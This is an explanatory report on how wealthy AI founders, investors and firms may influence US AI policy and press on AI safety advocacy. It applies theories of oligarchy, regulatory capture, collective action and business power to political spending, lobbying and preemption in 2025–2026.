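# Oligarchic Influence over AI Policy and Pressure on AI Safety Advocacy

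## What oligarchic influence and regulatory capture mean in AI policy

Oligarchic influence over AI policy is the political power that a few founders, investors and executives have over AI rules because of their personal wealth or control of large firms. The main question is whether and how these people can turn the state against those who ask for AI safety rules, or get officials to ignore them. The possible methods are familiar from older industries: access to leaders, election spending, lobbying, control of the expertise that governments rely on, campaigns to discredit opponents, and legal or contractual pressure. Most of the evidence comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026.

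AI safety advocacy means organised efforts to obtain rules, testing or restraint that reduce severe harm from AI. Its supporters often say that rich men are buying their way out of regulation. Their opponents answer that safety advocacy is a project of rich donors too, and of firms that want rules their smaller rivals cannot meet. Both sides use "oligarchy" and "capture" as insults, but scholars have defined both words, and their definitions help distinguish strong accusations from weak ones.

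### Oligarchy, lobbying and patronage

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters wrote *Oligarchy*, the standard modern book on the subject. Its opening chapter, *The Material Foundations of Oligarchy* (2011), begins by criticizing social scientists for using the word constantly but inconsistently, and for seldom applying it to rich democracies because they assume that elections have done away with oligarchs. Winters defines oligarchy in terms of wealth. In These Times' *Oligarchy in the U.S.A* gives the plainest version of his definition, in which oligarchs are people, never corporations, who command enormous concentrations of wealth that they can use to defend or enlarge their own property and interests, whether or not they personally own that wealth. Oligarchy is the politics of defending it. The distinction between commanding wealth and owning it matters in AI because a chief executive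 can direct a very valuable company while holding a small part of it.

Not everyone with power is an oligarch. In the FORO interview *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters classes Gandhi and Martin Luther King as elites rather than oligarchs because their power came from the admiration of millions of people, who could withdraw it. People cannot take away an oligarch's power by changing their minds. Winters adds that oligarchs disagree about many policies but share the one aim of protecting their fortunes.

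Wealth defence fits taxation better than AI safety as a political aim. A testing requirement may cost a company money, but it does not redistribute the founder's fortune, and a founder may oppose it out of a sincere belief that faster AI is good for everyone. *Billionaires* (Hägel, 2012), a review of Winters's book, objected that the exclusive focus on wealth defence may underestimate what the very rich do in politics. That objection is a good one here, so "oligarchic influence" is the more useful term, because it covers political power that comes from wealth or from control of a large firm, whatever the motive.

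In ordinary business lobbying, a company or trade association pays people to argue its case to officials, and the managers who approve the budget answer to a board. A billionaire spending personal money can back any candidate or cause on a whim and answer to nobody. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) puts Elon Musk's contributions to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election at $250 million. In practice the two kinds of spending overlap, since a founder can use personal and company money for the same end.

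Bribery is narrower than oligarchic influence or regulatory capture. It is a crime in which a briber and an official agree on a payment for a particular act. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a 2014 book on capture, suspect that unspoken exchange is far more typical in the United States than explicit purchase. Patronage is the exchange of money or loyalty for appointments, access, contracts or favourable decisions, and much of it is legal. Influence may also need no exchange. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists channels that involve no corruption: the industry's superior expertise, its power to set the agenda, and the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate.

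### From Stigler to a test for capture

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules, or the bodies that make them, are steered toward a special interest and away from the public interest. The modern theory began with the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can ask the state for cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, or fixed prices, but cash attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to split it with every new refinery. The public-spirited explanation for the quota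 was national defence, which Stigler did not take seriously.

Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his theory. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were short and trucks competed hardest with trains. Stigler took this as a sign of the railways' political power. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, offer another explanation: states with long hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer of them. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that the deregulation of airlines, trucking and telecommunications a few years later fitted badly with a theory in which industries keep the rules that protect them.

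Later scholars widened the idea. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed work on revolving doors, lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes two definitions from that review. Under the narrow definition, capture is the process by which regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them. Under the broad one, it is any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The broad definition covers too much for this report, because it would count a safety group persuading a senator to add one clause to a bill as capture.

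The most demanding definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. For them, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should then do three things:

- set out what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
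- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry acted to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations of capture fail on the last point. Carpenter and Moss do not accept motive as a substitute for evidence that a firm acted, since almost every firm has a motive. Nor do they accept benefit, because a firm can gain from a rule by accident, through an official's mistake, or because the rule was good for everybody. They caution against misreading an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would come to share the railways' point of view as it aged. The letter shows only that Olney predicted capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

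In AI policy, even the public interest is hard to define. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, asked what regulation should achieve, and got 14 different goals. Experts in 15 of the interviews named preventing harm, but other goals, such as innovation and competitiveness, can conflict with it. Someone who thinks the public gains most from fast development will not see a weakened safety rule as a move away from the public interest.

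Capture also comes in degrees. For Moss and Carpenter, a regulation with benefits B and costs K is worth having if B − K is at least some threshold η. Capture that causes a loss C is strong if it pushes the total below that threshold, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if the public still benefits on net. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. Evidence that industry has shaped a rule to its advantage therefore doesn't, by itself, justify repealing the rule.

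### Two accusations of opposite kinds

Stigler was describing protective capture, in which rules shelter established firms. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms weaken or remove rules they dislike. They name preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, as a common tool of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, federal banking agencies used preemption to exempt national banks from state mortgage laws.

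The charge of corrosive capture in AI also centres on preemption. Birhane and colleagues cite President Trump's executive order against state AI regulation as a case of government weakening oversight. They see it as part of a wider pattern that includes a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Whether the order went against the public interest is disputed, since a developer may have to follow many state laws at once. Dickinson cites a count of about 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. It is even harder to establish that the spending led to the order. The spending shows that rich people wanted light rules and paid to get them, but the president might have signed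 the order anyway. Carpenter and Moss also caution that deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had some say in it.

A letter that OpenAI sent to the White House science office in March 2025 illustrates the charge that firms use policy to seek protection from competition. It described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended banning its models. Dickinson cites the letter while arguing that dominant firms promote rules that they are best placed to satisfy. The proposal closely resembles the oil quota, which also involved a domestic industry, a cheap foreign product and an appeal to national security. But a security argument can be correct even if it is self-serving, and the letter is only a request, so it meets only part of the test until policy changes because of it.

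Critics more often direct the charge of protectionism at safety rules. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. In the theory, Baptists campaign sincerely against Sunday liquor sales, with quiet support from bootleggers who profit from the ban. Large AI companies would be the bootleggers, profiting from the rules that safety advocates sincerely support.

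Wei and colleagues found that public argument about AI mostly assumes the kind of capture Stigler described, in which incumbents seek strict rules such as licences, while most of the experts they consulted feared weak regulation or none. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some companies that allege capture, such as Andreessen Horowitz. Moss and Carpenter think that pressure to shrink regulation is now considerably more common across industries than pressure to expand it, partly because every firm can unite behind lower costs, whereas an entry barrier sets firms against each other. This is a reason to expect corrosive capture in AI, but it doesn't show that it has happened. In early 2024, most of the experts Wei and colleagues consulted did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though much of the spending at issue came later.

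### Who is involved, and what safety advocates want

Frontier AI firms develop the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI. Their suppliers include the chipmaker Nvidia, and their investors include Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and a few named individuals to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The individuals include OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Dark money groups are politically active organisations that need not disclose their donors.

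The total measures the size of the industry's political spending but not its direction, because it combines money from opposing sides. Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz are the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light, uniform federal rules. Anthropic is a large backer of Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards.

The government actors are the president and White House staff, members of Congress, state legislators and governors, and the agencies. The agency closest to the subject is CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, formerly called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. Most safety groups are non-profits, and wealthy donors fund much of their work.

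Their demands range from modest to drastic. Many groups want developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, preferably with outsiders checking the results. Incident reporting rules would require companies to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong, much as airlines do. Transparency rules would make companies publish their safety plans and test results, and liability rules would let victims recover damages, giving companies a financial reason to be careful. Some advocates want to slow development, or to halt it for the most powerful systems until researchers know how to control them.

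Advocates disagree about most of this. Those who want a halt tend to see testing rules as an excuse to continue a race that should stop, while supporters of testing rules tend to think a halt is politically hopeless. They also disagree about whether to work with the companies. Birhane and colleagues, who care most about rights, labour and accountability, count Anthropic as part of "Big AI", while other advocates treat it as an ally. So a politician who rejects one safety proposal has not necessarily turned against safety advocacy as a whole.

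### Grades of evidence

Claims about influence over AI policy vary in how well they are supported, so this report sorts them into four grades. A claim is *documented* if a filing, a law, a contract, a court record or an on-the-record statement supports it. It is *reported* if journalists rely on sources they do not name. It is *alleged* if an interested party asserts it without such support. It is *possible* if it fits the known motives and opportunities but there is no further evidence for it.

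Claims about the same event can have different grades. AI companies' donations to President Trump's second inauguration are documented. Campaign Legal Center calls the fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery", which is an allegation from a group that campaigns for stricter election law. An unnamed aide's account of what a donor asked for would count as reported. A claim that a gift changed a later decision would count as possible if the only evidence were that the decision came after the gift.

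Birhane and colleagues compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The count is a good guide to the tactics that journalists describe, but the researchers say it does not measure the extent of capture.

Influence is hardest to prove when the politician already agrees with the donor. Suppose a senator has opposed technology regulation for a decade, receives help from Leading the Future, and votes against a testing bill. The senator would probably have voted the same way without the money. The money may still have mattered by keeping the senator in office or making the bill's defeat a higher priority, but neither effect would be visible in the voting record. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar case from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Later writers attributed the decision to established stations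 that wanted to keep rivals out. Historians who went back to the records found no sign of improper pressure, and found that every major interest group, including listeners, had wanted the same decision.

Better evidence comes from cases where agreement cannot explain the result: an official reverses a stated position soon after meeting a donor, a bill acquires a lobbyist's wording, or a legislator drops a measure that their constituents support. Such cases are rarer than accusations, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real capture. Winters would expect it to miss a lot, because he argues that much oligarchic influence is never visible. He may be right, but an account that treats missing evidence as a sign of power cannot be disproved, so invisible influence should be graded only as possible until somebody finds a record of it.

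## Why a few rich founders can outweigh a large public

A handful of founders and firms can defeat a much larger public in politics by openly outspending and outlasting it, even when the public has more to gain than they have to lose. Everyone involved can be acting legally and sensibly. Economists and political scientists have explained how this happens since the 1960s, and their theories give reasons to expect rich AI founders to win some fights over AI rules and lose others.

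### Who has a reason to organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest do not necessarily act together to pursue it. The difficulty arises with collective goods, which benefit every member of a group whether or not that member helped pay for them, as a law benefits everyone who wanted it.

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI firms $2 billion and would be worth $60 to each of 250 million people. The firms would lose $10 billion and the public would gain $15 billion, so the country would be $5 billion better off. Now suppose that a $100 million campaign against the rule would cut its chance of passing by ten percentage points. One firm could pay for the whole campaign and still profit, because a ten-point lower chance of losing $2 billion saves it $200 million on average.

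A campaign for the rule, with the same cost and the same effect, would be an even better investment for the public. If everyone gave 40 cents, everyone would get an expected $6 back. But a self-interested citizen keeps the 40 cents, because they still get the $6 if the others pay, and their 40 cents achieves nothing if the others don't. Most people would never hear of the rule, since following a technical bill takes more than $6 worth of anyone's time.

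Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the collective good to pay for it alone, as each of the five firms would here. The 250 million citizens are a "latent" group, in which no one's contribution is large enough for others to notice. Collective action gets harder as a group grows, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks while the cost of finding and coordinating members rises.

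Large groups do sometimes organise, but Olson thought they needed a "selective incentive" to do so, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributes. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau in huge numbers after the First World War because members had first call on government-funded agricultural advisers. Then an agreement restricted how much the advisers could do for the organisation, and membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though the Farm Bureau was winning laws that farmers liked during those years. Farmers had apparently been paying for the advice, and the lobbying was a by-product. AI safety groups have few such benefits to offer their members.

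Industries rarely need such inducements. Olson reports that 153 of 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. A very large company with a concern of its own doesn't need an association, because it is a "group of one" and can hire a lobbyist itself.

The sums at stake in AI fit this pattern. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion. A policy that changed either company's value by one per cent would gain or cost its owners about $10 billion, more than 50 times the industry's roughly $180 million in political gifts before the 2026 midterms. Political spending on this scale would therefore pay for itself even if it seldom worked.

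Olson argued that single industries can win tariffs and tax loopholes, but that business as a whole does not dominate politics. The business community is itself a large latent group, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social welfare. An industry is strongest when it is the only organised force on an issue, and weaker on questions that divide the whole nation, where it faces unions and other large organisations. The AI industry may lose some of its advantage in this way as arguments about jobs, electricity and children's safety bring in more opponents.

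Olson also thought the theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic groups, and philanthropy pays for much of AI safety advocacy. A rich donor who cares enough about AI risk can pay for advocacy on the public's behalf without waiting for anybody else, as the largest firm does for its industry. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, adds that politics, technology and culture affect which groups organise, as well as their size. So the theory explains why the public will be badly organised on AI, but it cannot show that nobody will speak for the public.

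### What a contribution buys

Politicians who take an industry's money still have to win votes, and they usually care somewhat about the public. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) introduced the standard model of how politicians weigh that money against the public's welfare. The model was designed for tariffs, but the same reasoning applies to any rule that helps some people and harms others.

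In the model, the government chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + aW

where C is the money it receives in contributions and W is the welfare of the whole population, measured in dollars. The number a is the government's exchange rate between the two: it would give up a dollars of contributions for one more dollar of public welfare. Each organised group offers a contribution that depends on the policy chosen.

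A group that stands to lose a dollar will pay up to a dollar to prevent the loss. The government therefore counts that dollar once as a possible contribution and again, with weight *a*, because the group's members are also part of the population. Organised interests have a total weight of 1 + *a*, while everyone else has a weight of *a*.

If a rule costs organised firms 10 and benefits an unorganised public by 25, and a is 0.5, the public's gain counts as 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the firms' loss counts as 1.5 × 10 = 15. The rule fails, even though it would leave the country better off by 15. It passes only if 25a is greater than 10(1 + a), which means a must be more than two thirds.

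| Weight on public welfare (a) | Public's gain, weighted | Firms' loss, weighted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 | fails |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 15 | fails |
| 2/3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | tie |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | passes |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | passes |

In the second row, the rule would raise total welfare by 15, which the government values at 7.5, so it would drop the rule for any contribution above 7.5. The firms would pay up to 10, so a deal is possible. At a = 1, the government would want 15, which is more than the firms would pay, so they would accept the rule.

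In general, a rule with benefit B and cost K passes only if a is greater than K/(B − K). The five-firm rule, with a benefit of 15 and a cost of 10, needs an a above 2. Rules that do only slightly more good than harm are therefore the easiest for an industry to block, while a government would have to care very little about public welfare to sell off a rule with enormous benefits.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (1995), Grossman and Helpman assume that unorganised people take part in politics only as voters, and they take as given which industries have organised. They also treat the government as a single decision-maker, although the United States has a president, two chambers of Congress and fifty states. The basic model leaves out uncertainty about what a policy is worth, which is what most of the argument about AI safety concerns. It can accommodate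 threats more easily, since Grossman and Helpman suggest in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000) that a threat can be treated as a gift promised to the politician's opponent.

The assumption about unorganised people matters most. Suppose safety groups and their donors represent a share s of the public's gain and bid for it as the firms do. That share then gets the higher weight. With a at 0.5, the public's weighted total becomes 12.5 + 25s, which exceeds the firms' 15 when s is above a tenth. In the model, a movement that organises a small part of the public can therefore change the result, which may be why both sides in AI politics pay so much attention to who funds the other.

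Economists' estimates of a suggest that money does not rule Washington. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American import barriers in 1983. They estimated that the government put a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, which makes a about 49. At that value, firms facing a loss of 10 could block only rules worth less than about 10.2 to the public. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, estimated a for 54 countries and got 0.06 for Nepal, 0.16 for Bangladesh and 2.72 for India. Nearly all the countries with values above 10 were rich. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga thought the earlier American estimates unreasonably high, but their own figure for the United States was still many times those of the poorest countries.

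These numbers don't apply directly to AI. A tariff on steel hurts car makers, who also have lobbyists, and when lobbies cancel each other out, the government can look more public-spirited than it is. *Selling 'Protection for Sale'* questions the evidence for the model more broadly. It points out that the trade theory behind the model centers on the terms of trade (the prices a country gets for its exports relative to what it pays for imports), which trade lawyers and policymakers almost never mention. An estimate for AI would require many comparable decisions, and governments have made few.

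The later versions of the model are more useful here, because they explain where a comes from. In Gawande and colleagues' account of an election between two parties, the weight on public welfare is

((1 − α)/α) × (f/h)

where α is the share of voters who are uninformed about the policy, h is how well campaign spending sways those voters, and f is larger when voters see less difference between the parties on other matters. If half the voters are uninformed, the first fraction is 1. If nine tenths are uninformed, it is one ninth. The same politicians would then care nine times less about public welfare on an obscure issue than on one that half the country followed. Their comparison of countries supports the general idea, since governments put more weight on welfare where more of the population was informed.

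American AI policy has most of the features that lower this weight. Few voters could describe a model-testing bill, the parties are far apart on other issues, and political advertising is plentiful. In Grossman and Helpman's model, interest groups typically give to both parties and rarely give more than the minimum needed to have influence. Campaign Legal Center describes AI money going to sympathetic candidates of either party. If groups do give only the minimum, the size of a donation is a poor measure of what the donor got for it.

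### Power that needs no lobbying

Both theories so far concern things that firms do, but the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business has power even before it acts. In a market economy, private managers decide where to build, whom to hire and how much to invest. A government can forbid them to do some things, but it can't order them to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. Officials who want jobs and growth before the next election will look after business even if no lobbyist asks them to. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. Later writers call it structural power, meaning influence that a firm has because the state depends on its investment or technology.

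Reviewing Lindblom's book, The New York Review of Books agreed that political scientists had been wrong to treat corporations, unions and churches as rival interest groups of roughly the same kind. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* gives a recent example from the German state of Brandenburg, where a social democratic government had to deal with Elon Musk over a large Tesla factory.

The American state depends on frontier AI firms for several reasons, including economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Furman added that some other investment would have taken its place without the AI boom, so the figure overstates what the economy would have lost. Even so, a president or treasury secretary would hesitate to support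 a law that might slow AI investment. Savers also depend on the industry. Campaign Legal Center notes that Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company, and puts the American AI market at about $41 billion in revenue in 2025 and, by some measures, already over $100 billion in 2026.

The government also uses AI companies' products. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Palantir, which Campaign Legal Center describes as a kind of AI consultancy, builds custom systems for government agencies, including in defence. An agency that has rebuilt its work around a company's model will not want that company to get into serious trouble.

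Dependence on a firm gives it more power when there are few alternatives. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of business use of language models through programming interfaces. The figure comes from an interested party and leaves out consumers, but it gives an idea of how concentrated the market was.

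At some of these firms, control is even more concentrated. Meta issues a class of shares with ten votes each, which gives Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes with less than a fifth of the stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, by the same method. A chief executive can also be powerful without such shares. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. So a government that depends on one of these companies may in practice depend on one or two people, whose political opinions matter more than those of an ordinary manager.

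A founder's structural power is strongest when the firm can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. A car maker can choose between Brandenburg and Poland, and a frontier AI firm can choose between Texas and California. That choice gives the AI firm a good deal of power over individual states, but it would struggle to leave the United States, where it has its chips, data centres, investors and researchers. It could build less or more slowly, but its rivals might then overtake it, so a threat to stop investing over a modest testing rule is hard to believe.

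Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, describes structural power as mutual dependence and stresses that it varies from firm to firm. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government courted German car makers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks, although both were big international businesses. After the 2008 financial crisis, British banks stopped defending their common interests once they knew that harsh reform was coming, and each fought for its own. AI firms could divide in the same way. Some already favour stronger safeguards than others, and a government with several suppliers can risk a dispute with one of them.

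AI companies can argue that regulation would let China win, an argument car makers and banks mostly lacked. If the United States slows its own developers, the reasoning goes, China will build the most powerful systems first and gain a military and economic advantage that no safety rule could make up for. The argument presents the firms' private losses as national ones. In the Grossman–Helpman model, it would no longer be true that the firms lose 10 and the public gains 25 from the rule, because the public would share the loss.

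Whether this argument is right depends on the rule. A long halt by American companies alone could plausibly end the country's lead. A requirement to test models before release and report serious accidents would take some staff and perhaps a few weeks, and it is hard to see how that would decide a contest between two large countries. It might even help, if it stopped a developer from releasing something that damaged American networks. The argument is strongest against the most drastic safety proposals, but opponents of regulation often use it against modest ones too, where it is weak.

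Structural power does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires the industry to have acted. A senator who drops a bill for fear of lower investment may have had no contact with any company, and may even be right about the investment. Structural power probably affects AI policy, but it is usually only a possible explanation in any particular case.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could also make rulers less dependent on the public, and they compare it to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need of healthy, educated taxpayers, and many oil states invest less in their people as a result. If AI systems did most of the work, the state could draw its revenue from a few AI companies. If they also did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of people who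 might refuse an order. Strikes and mass resignations would then put little pressure on the government, which would depend instead on the owners of the AI systems.

The main objection is that rulers have reasons to respect citizens besides needing their labour. Pensioners in democracies do well politically without working, because they vote. Norway was a solid democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so institutions that are already strong can survive sudden wealth. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions help. The argument also concerns a future economy, because individual income and payroll taxes still supply most US federal revenue. It works better as a warning about later concentrations of power than as an explanation of AI policy in 2026.

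### Quiet issues and noisy ones

Business sometimes loses, which would not happen if organisation, money and investment were all on its side. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) offers an explanation based on a study of hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Takeovers can lead to layoffs and break long-standing bargains with workers, yet voters rarely pay attention to the rules about them. Political parties mostly avoided the subject, and organised managers made the rules.

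*Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), a chapter of the same book, states the main finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is how much public attention an issue gets. When it is low, legislators defer to people who seem to understand the subject, usually people from the industry. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, when salience jumps, politicians see something to gain, journalists find the details worth learning, and the public may demand solutions that business dislikes. Salience jumped for accountants' conflicts of interest, for example, after the energy company Enron collapsed.

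Unlike the Grossman–Helpman model, Culpepper attributes business influence to lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and explicitly not to campaign donations. Both accounts, though, hold that an uninformed public makes business stronger. If Culpepper is right, counting donations would miss much of the AI industry's influence on technical rules, and limiting donations would do little to reduce that influence.

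By 2026 some AI issues had drawn wide public attention. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 per cent said they wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

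Those two majorities are of similar size, but they probably do not have the same political force. A data centre has neighbours, a planning meeting and perhaps an effect on the electricity bill, and a councillor who votes for it can expect to hear from angry residents. A rule about testing models has none of these. People will support it when a pollster asks, but answering takes a few seconds and is little evidence of whether they would change their vote over it. The percentage in favour of a policy does not measure its salience, which is how much people notice and care about it.

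Culpepper's theory therefore predicts that AI firms will do worst on visible subjects such as data centres and chatbots that harm children. They should do best on questions that few people follow, such as how much computing power brings a model under a law, what counts as an incident, or whether a clause in a federal bill overrides state rules. Much of what safety advocates want depends on these details, so a company could lose the public argument about whether to regulate AI and still get most of what it wanted through a law's definitions.

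An industry can also win when the public is paying attention. In Culpepper's Swiss examples, business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on inheritance tax, because its associations stayed united and persuaded people that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms. AI companies can make similar arguments about start-ups and China.

The large and very public political spending by AI donors is a little puzzling on this theory. If they could get what they wanted quietly, it would be foolish to attract attention with super PACs. Perhaps they expected AI policy to attract public attention anyway and wanted allies in Congress before it did. They may also have misjudged, and the spending itself gave voters and journalists a reason to take an interest.

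### How often the rich get their way

The arguments so far about who should win are theoretical. The best-known attempt to find out who does win in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

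For each question, they estimated the views of people with median incomes and of people at the 90th income percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded how many of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and how strongly. They put all three measures into one regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant.

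Taken alone, the views of average citizens seemed to matter a good deal, with a coefficient of 0.64 when every measure was scaled from 0 to 1. When the views of the affluent and of interest groups were included, it fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for the affluent was 0.76 and for interest groups 0.56. When one in five affluent people supported a change, the government adopted it about 18 per cent of the time, and when four in five did, about 45 per cent. The press took these results as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. The Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, welcomed them in *American Oligarchy* (2014) as systematic evidence of imbalances it had until then seen only case by case.

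The critics mostly used the same data. Bashir (2015) ran simulations and found that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. Middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things (the correlation in Gilens and Page's data is 0.78), so the regression has to estimate each group's separate influence from relatively few disagreements, using imperfect measures of both groups' opinions. Bashir also noted that the full model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in what the government did.

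Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), compared how affluent and middle-income people ranked policies. Even where affluent people supported a policy more than middle-income people did, the two groups generally liked the same proposals most. Policy therefore ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent.

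*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) counts how often the affluent and the middle class got the policies they wanted. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent, a small advantage that few people would call oligarchy.

Gilens and Page replied that getting what you want because richer people want it too is not influence. That is a fair point about democracy, but it doesn't make the estimate of 0.03 reliable. The critics have shown that the data cannot separate the two groups well enough to support the claim that average citizens have almost no influence. The finding about interest groups is less affected, since most of the criticism concerns the comparison between income groups.

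The study provides little evidence about AI founders. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is close to what two senior teachers might earn together and far below the income of someone like Marc Andreessen. Gilens and Page argued that the truly rich probably had more influence than this group, but they had no data on it. The 53–47 result also doesn't show that billionaires are weak, because it didn't include any billionaires' opinions.

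The choice of questions matters too. Sunlight Foundation describes them as high-salience issues, and pollsters tend to ask about things people have heard of. If Culpepper is right, business is weakest on these issues. The database omits the less publicized ones, where an AI company might rewrite a definition without any public argument.

One further result does apply to AI, because it concerns the political system more than any group within it. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time. American institutions give opponents many chances to stop a law, so whoever prefers the existing rules has an advantage before spending any money. This helps a founder who wants to prevent a federal testing law, but it hinders one who wants Congress to override the states' AI laws, which would also be a change.

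## Donations, appointments and direct calls to the president

The quickest way for a rich founder to change American AI policy is to persuade the president in person. Money matters here only if four things happen: the founder gives money or does the president a service, gains access because of it, asks for something when a decision is near, and gets a different decision as a result. Campaign filings often prove the gift, but private conversations leave much less evidence, so most accusations rest on good documents for the first step and guesswork for the later ones.

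### Whether donors get better meetings

The best evidence that donations lead to access comes from Congress. Donors tend to favour politicians who already agree with them, so a donor who gets a meeting might have got it anyway. Kalla and Broockman ran a randomised experiment to address this problem in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*.

In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party and none yet a cosponsor, asking each to meet with about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three by similarity and randomly picked one office in each group to receive an email that described the attendees as "local campaign donors". The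 other two offices received the same email with the words "local constituents" instead.

| Most senior person offered | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The percentages represent only eight of the donor offices (12.5 per cent) and three of the others (2.4 per cent). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), though the true ratio could be well above or below five to one. The evidence is weaker for meetings with members of Congress (p = 0.07).

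The experiment could not show that better meetings change policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group. It also could not show why the offices behaved as they did. They may have hoped for money or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the subject. Kalla and Broockman argue that a large cheque handed over in person should have at least as much effect as two changed phrases in an email.

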